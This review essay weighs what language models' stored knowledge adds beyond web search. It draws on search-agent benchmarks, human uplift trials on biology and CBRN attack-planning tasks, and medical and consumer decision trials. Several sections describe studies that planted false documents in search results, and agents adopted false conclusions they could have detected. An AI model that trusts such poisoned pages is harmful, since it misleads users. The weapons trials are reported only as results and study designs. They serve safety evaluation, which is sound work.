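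Stored knowledge thus helps a model reject absurd claims but not plausible errors, and on an unfamiliar subject the model lacks even that help. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four small imitation webs about invented people, companies and events, so that no model could know anything about them. GPT-5 answered 65.1% of questions correctly. When they put one false article at the top of the first page of results, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 18.2%, although the true articles were still there and there was no limit on how many it could read. It rarely searched further when sources disagreed. Checking a second source would often have revealed the conflict, because several independent articles supported each true claim and usually only one supported the false claim.

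The position of a false document in search results seems to matter less for agents than it does in studies of people. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted false documents among the search results for 100 research tasks. Agents endorsed the false conclusion in about 65% of reports whether the documents came first, last or in between. Across all the set-ups, a single planted document raised the rate of false conclusions from zero to 54.7%. But when the researchers asked five models with search to check the documents one at a time, all five labelled every document false. The agents could have caught the errors but didn't check. Telling them to verify claims, or having another agent check the finished report, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

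These researchers wrote their false pages to be convincing, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an agent is misled on the ordinary web. *SafeSearch* (2025) came closer to everyday conditions by giving one agent health questions with Google search on and off. When search changed the answer, the agent usually became more accepting of a risky treatment, often because it had read anecdotal blogs. In those cases, relying on the model's stored knowledge would have been safer.

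Citations let a reader check an agent's work if they point to the right pages. In the BrowseComp-Plus tests with embedding search, 92% of the documents o3 cited were ones the students had marked as evidence, compared with 83% for GPT-5, 59% for Claude Opus 4 and 20% for Qwen3-32B. These percentages may be too low, because some of the other documents may also have supported the answers. GPT-5 cited at least one document in 98% of its answers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only 59%. When an answer has no citation, a reader can't tell whether it came from a page or from the model's weights.

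Consumer products did worse on news. In a 2025 audit by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters found serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers from four assistants. The audit tested the free versions available in mid-2025, and newer ones may well do better.

Agents may also retrieve good evidence without using it. *LiveBrowseComp* measured how often an agent mentioned a supporting document in its reasoning or answer within three rounds of retrieving it. All four models it examined did so less than a third of the time.

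### Combining many sources

Agents should have a larger advantage over people when a task involves hundreds of documents, and systematic reviews provide a way to check the result. Cao, Arora and colleagues built a system that screens records and extracts data from the articles it keeps (*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, 2025). They used it to redo and update 12 reviews by Cochrane, a nonprofit known for its strict methods. This took two days, and they estimated that it would have taken one person 12 years of work.

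During screening, the system kept about 97% of the studies that belonged in a review, while human reviewers kept 82%. The studies it added made the main result statistically significant in two reviews and no longer significant in one. The team that built the system also evaluated it, so an independent replication would be more useful than a more precise figure. People had also already chosen each review's question.

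Stored facts probably contributed little to this large gain, because the system read the articles and followed written criteria. A person could get most of the articles through a library but couldn't read them in two days.

### The case for a small model that looks things up

Some people who build language models expect stored knowledge to matter less and less. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed in 2025 that developers aim for a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that gives up most of its encyclopaedic knowledge and looks facts up instead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that year that his ideal was a very small model that reasons superbly and has access to every tool.

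The fixed-collection results partly support this view. With the search system that takes an agent's reasoning as input, Tongyi-DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter model trained specifically to do research, scored 66.3%, close to the 67.0% scored by the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss. *K-BrowseComp* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 46% on Korean questions, while the best Korean open model scored 10%. The Korean developers presumably trained their models on more Korean text, so skill at searching appears to matter more than local knowledge.

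Very small models have not managed this yet. *CAFE* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search and learn from feedback on its searches, which raised its score on the fixed collection from 4.4% to 7.7%. The scoring required an exact match, and the underlying model was already old, so a newer model of that size would probably do better.

A small core could still store a lot of knowledge. At Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter, 30 billion parameters could hold 60 billion bits, more than four times their estimate for English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. Even 4 billion parameters could hold over half of that material. Karpathy's proposal is therefore compatible with a model that knows more than any person, and the knowledge it gave up would mostly be obscure facts.

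Another argument is that stored knowledge makes no strategic difference because anyone can pay to use a model that has it. GPT-5's 22 searches per question on the fixed collection returned about 56,000 tokens of text. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so reading that much text once would cost about 56 cents, or several times that if the agent rereads earlier results at each step. Most people would pay that rather than spend two hours searching.

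If everyone can rent the same agent, it gives nobody a lead over rivals, but it can still be very valuable to each user. Providers can also limit what customers do with it. The public version of OpenAI's Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks that the model can do, so a developer or an uncontrolled system could use knowledge that customers can't.

### The case for a large store

The strongest reason to think stored knowledge will keep mattering is that agents use it to search. They based most of their queries on their own guesses, and their scores fell sharply on questions too new for them to have stored the answers. They still found 28% to 43% of those answers, about as many as people or somewhat more, so a model can often find facts it doesn't already know. The 9-point estimate for MiniMax is consistent with stored knowledge being helpful to search but not essential.

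Search also takes time. An agent that needs 20 or 30 searches to answer a question is too slow for conversation, or for any task that requires thousands of facts, when a model could answer from memory. The delay matters less for a single important question, where waiting a few minutes does little harm. Faster search will narrow the difference, but each round still can't start until the previous one finishes.

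A third worry is that access can be cut off. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 29% of its BrowseComp score when it lost its tools, and MiniMax kept 61%, so a large store of knowledge can partly make up for the loss of search. But agents use that knowledge poorly when their searches find no support for an answer. *LiveBrowseComp* also tested six models on the fixed collection after removing every document that supported the answers. They averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% for the same models without search. Some of this drop may reflect reasonable caution, since an agent that withholds an unsupported guess scores zero. But the irrelevant documents also seem to have led agents away from answers they would otherwise have given.

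Pollution of the web is a reason to store knowledge, since a model that already knows the truth can reject a false page, but this protection often fails in practice. *ClashEval* shows that stored knowledge helps against the least plausible pages, yet models in that study gave up correct knowledge more often than not when shown false ones. The agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiment endorsed conclusions that models could identify as false when asked. Better checking would protect them more than additional facts would. Training text can be polluted too, and an error in the weights is harder to trace than one on a page.

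The remaining argument for stored knowledge concerns text that search engines don't reach, such as the closed books on which several developers have trained. None of these tests can settle it. Question writers for BrowseComp and *LiveBrowseComp* have to confirm that each answer is on the open web, which excludes facts that only a large store of knowledge in the model could supply. Each question also includes clues that describe what to look for. Swanson had no such clues when he linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, so these tests don't show whether an agent would have thought to look for that link.

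## Trials of biology and weapons-related tasks with internet-only controls

Tests of search agents don't involve human users. Researchers concerned about weapons have run several trials with internet-only controls to find out what a model adds for someone who can already search. These trials have used written plans, test questions and laboratory work.

### Two null results from 2024

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had 15 small teams plan a biological attack on paper. Some had only the internet, while others also had a language model. RAND found no significant difference in how viable the two groups' plans were (p = 0.64), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). If models made no difference, chance would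 still produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. The models dated from the summer of 2023 and sometimes refused to help.

OpenAI's study, also from 2024, tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the web. On a ten-point scale, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than the experts with only the web. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41. OpenAI did not find these differences statistically significant.

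With groups this small, even a useful gain could look like chance. Suppose, for illustration, that scores within each group had a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two groups of 25 would have a standard error of 2 × √(2/25) = 0.57 points, so the experts' gain of 0.88 would be about one and a half standard errors. LeCun was probably thinking of results like these when he said in 2024 that studies showed no benefit over a search engine. The studies did not find a large benefit from 2023 models, but they could not rule out a moderate one.

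### Keeping models out of the control group

By 2025, search engines often put a model's summary above their results, so telling an internet-only group to avoid chatbots was not enough to keep them from seeing model output. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) set the strictest controls, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They supplied the laptops and phones and blocked all known language-model tools on both the devices and the network, including the summaries in search results. They also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read discussion forums but not post. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted using AI tools occasionally. Excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

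Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, relied more on trust. They told control participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which omits the summaries, and tracked use of the models on their own platform, but couldn't rule out use elsewhere. However, most people doing the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good scores, so they had little reason to cheat.

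A little cheating in the control group would make models look slightly less useful than they are. If people score 5% with the web and 17% with a model, and a tenth of the control group secretly uses a model, the control group's score rises only to 6.2%.

Participants also know which group they are in, because a chatbot can't be replaced with a placebo. Those without a chatbot may try less hard, or those with one may expect to do well. Hong and colleagues reduced the related risk of assessors favouring one group by mixing samples from both groups before assessment.

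The choice of control group determines what a trial measures. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that it measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker. That baseline is sensible for estimating how much models have changed the risk overall, but it doesn't show what a new model adds for someone who already uses last year's model.

### Anthropic's trials

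The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI developers and lists a trial for only one of them, Anthropic. It evidently omits OpenAI's 2024 study. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift as notable and say it contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

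In 2026 Anthropic reported a harder trial whose participants had more expertise. Biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
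|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

According to Anthropic, the biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable, and even the best protocol had two, so none was workable as written.

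The Opus 4.6 group also did worse than the group with the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic ran the Opus 4.5 trial separately, with its own control group of 11, and gave participants four days instead of three to spend their 16 hours. The extra day to think, or chance differences between groups of ten, could easily outweigh a modest improvement in the model.

For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic ran a chemistry trial in which seven chemists with doctorates had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the control group. Even the most extreme ranking, with all three control participants below the other seven, would occur by chance once in 120 times. A trial of this size can therefore detect a very large difference, but it provides little information about how large the difference is.

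Anthropic has also compared specialists with generalists in a trial where everyone had a model. Each pair consisted of a biologist with a doctorate and someone skilled at using language models, and had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. With Mythos 5, two of the three generalist pairs beat all three pairs that included a plant-disease specialist. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools.

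When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists came out slightly ahead, though graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. The specialists had noticed technical trade-offs that the model didn't mention. These exercises suggest that a model can supply much of what a specialist knows and a generalist doesn't. But no team worked with the web alone, so the number of days saved is the graders' estimate rather than a measurement.

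Anthropic doesn't run such trials for every model. It used only automated tests to assess Claude Opus 5 for biological and chemical risks, because it judged that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5.

### Eight sets of biology questions

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger trial of written and computer-based work. Their participants had little or no experience with complex biological experiments. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Those in the treatment group could use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could also send one request an hour to Gemini Deep Research, a search agent.

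The trial combined two designs. Ten people without a scientific background answered the multiple-choice and short written questions, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the long problems and coding tasks, and most of them did just one task, either with or without models. The first design compares people with themselves, which removes differences in ability, but the results on six of the eight test sets come from only ten people.

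Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The summary of the paper calls this "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying these odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, and converting back gives

0.219 ÷ (1 + 0.219) = 18%

Accuracy therefore rose about 3.6-fold. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, which corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27% if the starting accuracy is exactly 5%.

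The difference between the two ratios is clearer on some individual tests. The ratios below treat average scores as if they were success rates.

| Test | Web only | Web and models | Ratio of scores | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| A coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 17.5 |
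| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Models helped on seven of the eight test sets. On three of the four sets with an expert comparison, novices with a model also outscored experts who had only the web.

Novices in both groups were overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure, those with models scored about 45% on average and those without scored about 35%, so models somewhat improved people's judgment of their own answers.

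### When everyone had the key paper

Long-Form Virology, the last row of the table, was the exception. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone who attempted it the published paper describing the method they needed. People with only the web scored 58.2%, and people who also had models scored 53.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper turned a literature search into a reading task. If so, much of the models' advantage on other tasks may have come from giving people the right information, whether the models remembered it or found it. It would also mean that ordinary readers with some scientific training could use that information once they had it, so a good librarian could have provided much of the same benefit.

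This is the most useful evidence from these trials about what models contribute, but it is weak. Zhang and colleagues accidentally left a required section out of the instructions to participants on this task, and models sometimes refused to help with it. The task also differed from the multiple-choice tests in format and in who attempted it. A direct test would give the paper to a random half of each group. The explanation would hold if models helped only the people without the paper. If models helped neither half, something else about the task must be responsible.

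People's own accounts of how models helped don't settle the question either. 35% of respondents said explanations of concepts had been most useful, 25% said finding information, and 12% said spotting errors. But when Zhang and colleagues used language models to classify the written responses, they found that access to models increased the correction of major errors much more than it increased the listing of sources. Access did not clearly change how often people explained things or did research independently. This classification is also inconclusive, because it can miss work that people didn't write down.

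### Why novices scored below the models

Models alone often outscored novices with models. On a test of molecular biology, novices with models scored 25.3%, while models alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 42.2% and 60.5%.

Participants had each question as a document and could copy it into a model. Anyone who did that and submitted the answer unchanged should have scored about as well as the model they chose. Part of the gap between participants' scores and the best model's score may exist because participants often used other models. The rest must come from what they asked and what they did with the answers.

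About 83% of the participants who had models tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Checking helps only if the checker can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models did better. This is a correlation, though, and people may defer more on questions where the model is obviously competent.

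The marking also punished unnecessary changes, because several of the tests shared the Virology Capabilities Test's all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 five-statement questions completely right, and a novice then changes one of the five statements at random on 25 of them. About 10 of those 25 answers were right and are now wrong. Even if each of the other 15 contained exactly one error, a random change would fix only 3 of them. The score falls from 40 to 33. (These figures are invented.)

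On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, novices using models outscored the best model alone, 27.8% to 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model is valuable on open-ended questions. But the novices' lead may owe more to searching than to collaboration, because they could search the web and use a search agent, while the models answered from a single prompt. A few participants also found questions from the exam posted online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

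In Anthropic's virology trial, the model alone and the people using it performed more similarly. The five protocols that Mythos Preview wrote alone ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those that biologists wrote with its help. So even biologists with doctorates added little, on average, to what the model could do alone.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether people could do the laboratory work itself, which written answers can't show. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use language models before the researchers randomly assigned them to groups. One group had only the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

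The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions. Participants had to work out a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment without human help. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
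| Completed the core sequence | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates for growing cells were 62.5% and 79.7%, and that difference was significant. But excluding people who dropped out can bias the comparison, because access to a model might affect who stays. The group with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

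So few people finished the core sequence that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models doubled the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five laboratory tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and people. They estimated that access to language models would multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is a risk ratio, so the comparable figure for Zhang and colleagues' result is about 3.6, not 4.16. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that completion rates were low, and the range includes no benefit. The result still makes a large benefit on laboratory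 tasks unlikely, at least for novices using models from mid-2025.

People with models got further, even when they didn't finish. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of people with models than without reached each step but one. The probability that models helped people progress ranged from 81% to 96% depending on the task, which is suggestive to fairly strong evidence. Many people without models never got started, because they first had to find a suitable method and identify the materials. Models seem to have helped with this early research, much of which is searching for information.

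Models gave the clearest benefit in growing cells, a practical skill that depends on careful handling and on judging cells by eye. They could give step-by-step instructions for this. They did worse at assembling DNA, which required exact answers about sequences and materials that the models often got wrong. People who used models for this task asked for their first materials sooner than the control group but chose the right ones about as often.

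Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants may have split credit among several models, so this doesn't prove that YouTube helped more than all the models combined. But a video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see the models as less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

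### The Los Alamos pilot

A much smaller laboratory trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory had a result more favorable to models, but the evidence is much weaker. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 and were encouraged to use its deep research mode.

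On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If the model had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to it about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four people with the model had succeeded. The control group's total is unclear because Romero-Severson and colleagues report one more success, which would make two, but give the total as three.

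Experts also briefly helped participants who got stuck, so the trial didn't measure what novices can do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to distinguish the groups well. They recommend that future trials record in detail how people use a model instead of trying to reach statistical significance. Researchers can use such records to learn why a model helps, but they would still need a larger trial to estimate how much it helps.

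Their observations do show how advice can fail in the lab. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could see and hear kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text-based o1 seemed to avoid this mistake, but participants complained that reading its long answers slowed the work.

### Plans for four kinds of weapon

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, tested one of the company's models before release with 527 participants. Each participant had some relevant education but was not an expert, and each wrote a plan for a fictional attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The researchers divided them into three groups:

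| Group | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Plan without the model | Revise the plan with the model |
| Control only | Plan without the model | No task |
| Treatment only | Plan with the model | No task |

This design tests whether the model helps people create a plan, by comparing the plans that different groups wrote on day 1, and whether it helps them improve one, by comparing each crossover participant's two plans. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so the second comparison can't separate the model's help from the improvement people often make to a draft on a second day, whatever tools they have.

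Technical and security experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers called uplift material only if the model improved some measure by at least a tenth of that measure's scale. The improvement also had to be statistically significant after correcting for the number of measures tested, and it had to appear in both new and revised plans. Requiring both comparisons reduces the risk of mistaking the effect of an extra day's work for help from the model.

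Only the radiological plans met this standard. In the chemical domain, the revised plans improved in practical organisation but not in their science, and the researchers found no material uplift in the biological or nuclear domains. Amazon then added safeguards and retrained the model, and Gupta and colleagues report that it no longer exceeded the threshold when retested.

A strict standard makes false alarms less likely but can miss smaller effects, so a finding of "no material uplift" doesn't rule out a smaller one. The markers rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 69% of the chemical plans they assessed and 68% of the radiological plans. Expert-level instructions therefore didn't guarantee a plan materially better than one written with a search engine. People may have used the instructions badly, or the web may have been about as helpful.

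### Why the results differ

The kind of task explains some of the disagreement between Hong and colleagues, who found a small gain, and Zhang and colleagues, who found a large one. Both trials studied novices using models from the same period, so newer models can't explain the difference. Hong and colleagues tested laboratory work, which also requires equipment, materials and physical skill, and they judged people on finished work. Most of Zhang and colleagues' questions could be answered in a few lines. Converted to a ratio of success rates, Zhang and colleagues' confidence interval runs from about 2.4 to 5.3, which slightly overlaps Hong and colleagues' range of 0.74 to 2.62.

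Better models probably explain much of the change in results for written work since 2024. RAND and OpenAI tested models from 2023 and found no significant gain, while Anthropic found significant gains from later models, as did Zhang and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues' result for biology doesn't fit this pattern, but they tested a different company's model, with a demanding threshold, on plans that have no single right answer.

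It remains unclear whether novices or experts gain more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes the evidence from laboratory tasks as mixed and says uplift may depend on what users already know. Experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic observed that it helped most in the areas users knew least about. One warned that this could be an illusion, because people struggle to recognise errors outside their own field. With Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, while others carried them into their plans.

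A novice may therefore gain more relative to where they started, while an expert gets more usable work from the same model. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained more than students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience in biology changed how models affected participants' success in growing cells, but nearly all of their participants were novices, so there was little variation in experience to study. None of these trials compared experienced laboratory workers with and without models at the bench.

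Skill at using models may matter too, but the evidence for this is thin. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40 per cent of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture, even though a model might have recognised an unhealthy culture from one. Yet participants who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Those who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide any benefit. Anthropic's exercises pair each biologist with someone experienced with language models, which avoids the problem of inexperience but makes the results a poor guide to what an ordinary user could do.

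### The model's memory and its search engine

None of these trials isolates stored knowledge, which was not their purpose. In most of them, the people with a model also had the web, and often a search agent as well:

| Trial | Group with the model also had |
|---|---|
| RAND and OpenAI, 2024 | The web |
| Los Alamos | The web and deep research |
| Zhang and colleagues | The web and Gemini Deep Research |
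| Hong and colleagues | The web |
| Anthropic, virology | Search and research tools |

Hong and colleagues report that people with models ran fewer web searches than the control group. The models replaced some of that searching, but the drop doesn't show whether their answers came from stored knowledge or from material they looked up.

Anthropic's experts said Mythos Preview could compress weeks of reading across several fields into one session, but that it didn't consistently offer insights beyond the published literature. The time saved could come from either stored knowledge or retrieval. Their account gives little support to the idea that models supply secret knowledge. It fits better with the problem Don Swanson described, in which public facts are scattered across separate fields.

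Gupta and colleagues may have come closer to testing stored knowledge. They write that people without the model had a search engine "instead", which leaves unclear whether people with the model could search too. If they couldn't, and the model had no search tool, the trial compared the model's stored knowledge with the web. In that case, stored knowledge helped people at least as much as the web did in the radiological domain, but we can't tell from the trial how much it would have added for someone who had both.

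## Trials with search-engine controls in medicine, learning and everyday decisions

In several of the biology trials, a model working alone outscored the novices who used it. Researchers have also compared models with search engines on everyday tasks, such as deciding whether a headache needs an ambulance or which of two cars suits a delivery business. Some of these trials had more than a thousand participants. A few used models that couldn't search, so any facts they supplied came from their weights.

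### Members of the public with symptoms

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written descriptions of medical problems, ranging from a cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of the ten cases, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

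People who used a model were worse than the control group at naming relevant medical conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. With every model, fewer than 34.5% of answers included a relevant condition. If a third did, the odds ratio implies about 47% for the control group, or 1.4 times as many. The groups were about equally good at choosing what to do. Overall, 43% of their choices were right, compared with 20% for guessing.

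The models did much better alone, naming a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and choosing the right course of action 56.3% of the time when given the full text of a case. Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows at what point the models' advantage was lost.

| Stage | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the whole case | 95% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 69% |
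| Participant's final answer | Under 35% |

Models did worse in conversation partly because people left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

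Participants then had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were relevant, so they did little better than picking suggestions at random.

People who used the models did no better than people with their usual sources, and a lack of medical knowledge in the models can't explain this. On their own, Llama 3 named a relevant condition 99.2% of the time and GPT-4o 94.7%. Command R+, which the researchers included because it searches the web before answering, did so less often, at 90.8%. The weights evidently held nearly all the facts needed for these common conditions.

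The models' scores when working alone somewhat overstate how well they would do with real patients, who don't come with a case description that doctors helped write. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient, the simulated patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. This suggests that better communication could recover much of the accuracy lost when people used the models, though a model told to act as if it had no medical knowledge may still draw on what it knows. The participants also weren't ill, and the models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but don't know whether people using them will do better.

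### Doctors and medical students

Doctors should be better than the public at describing a case and judging a suggestion. An early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. The cases had never been published, so GPT-4 couldn't have memorised them. Graders who didn't know which doctors had used GPT-4 marked every doctor's reasoning and diagnoses.

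The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% over three runs. Goh and colleagues suggest that doctors may have written poor prompts, whereas the researchers had refined theirs in advance. Doctors may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. The trial didn't test either explanation.

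Other trials have found benefits. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients, using their usual resources either alone or with GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, 20 clinicians listed possible diagnoses for 302 difficult cases. They used either search engines and standard references, or the same resources plus AMIE, a language model optimised for diagnosis. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* tested 68 students, and nearly everyone in its control group used Google. The table compares these two trials with Goh and colleagues' earlier trial.

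| Task | Participants | Search or usual resources | With a model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and reasoning | 50 doctors | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Right diagnosis among the top ten | 20 clinicians | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Rheumatology diagnosis | 68 students | 32.4% | 77.5% | – |

Before using any aid, the clinicians listed the right diagnosis about 35% of the time. Search therefore accounted for roughly half of the improvement from search and AMIE together. A list counted as correct if any of its ten diagnoses was right, so the clinicians didn't have to choose among the model's suggestions, which Bean and colleagues' participants did badly. The cases came from published reports, and some may have been in AMIE's training data.

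The students gained much more. The study reports an odds ratio of 7.0, but the ratio of success rates is only 2.4. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right, compared with none of the control group. Many web pages describe the disease, so the students without a model probably failed because they didn't think of it or couldn't turn the symptoms into a useful query. If so, the model helped by suggesting a name that the students could have looked up.

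A language model makes a larger difference when it replaces a doctor than when it assists one. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's suggestions covered 76.1% of the useful diagnoses in 67 cases of stomach and bowel disease, compared with 45.5% for specialists using search engines or other traditional resources.

Unlike these trials, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* measured whether patients got better. The 2025 trial included 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers used electronic records with or without a model's help. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but this could be chance. The control group was not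 specifically a search-engine group, so the trial is better evidence of a model's practical value in a clinic than of its value beyond search. Failures were also rare, which left little room for improvement.

### Choosing a car

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) comes close to a direct comparison of stored knowledge and the web. In the study, 90 Americans each made five choices between two sport utility vehicles for a delivery business. The better vehicle had more cargo space relative to its length. One group used a search engine built on Bing, and the other used GPT-3.5 without web access.

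| | Search engine | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 min | 1.6 min |
| Right on the four easy choices | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Right on the hard choice | 93% | 47% |

The hard choice involved the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 tended to give the vehicle's cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down. The researchers chose this vehicle because the model got it wrong, so the 47% shows what happens when a model errs, not how often it errs. Taken at face value, the figures imply that people using the model would make worse choices overall than people using search if more than about 6% of choices were like this one. The model group's 3-point lead on the easy choices could be due to chance. Without that lead, an even smaller share of hard choices would put the group behind.

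GPT-3.5 could also give the right answer about the 4Runner. All 11 people who sent it four or more queries received accurate replies and chose correctly. Of the 30 who sent only one query, 23 received a wrong answer and accepted it, and most of those 23 had pasted in the whole question. The model's weights therefore seem to have held the right figure, but the model often didn't give it when the question required four measurements and a calculation. A person using a search engine could have made the same mistake about the seats, but would have seen the figure on a page that might explain it.

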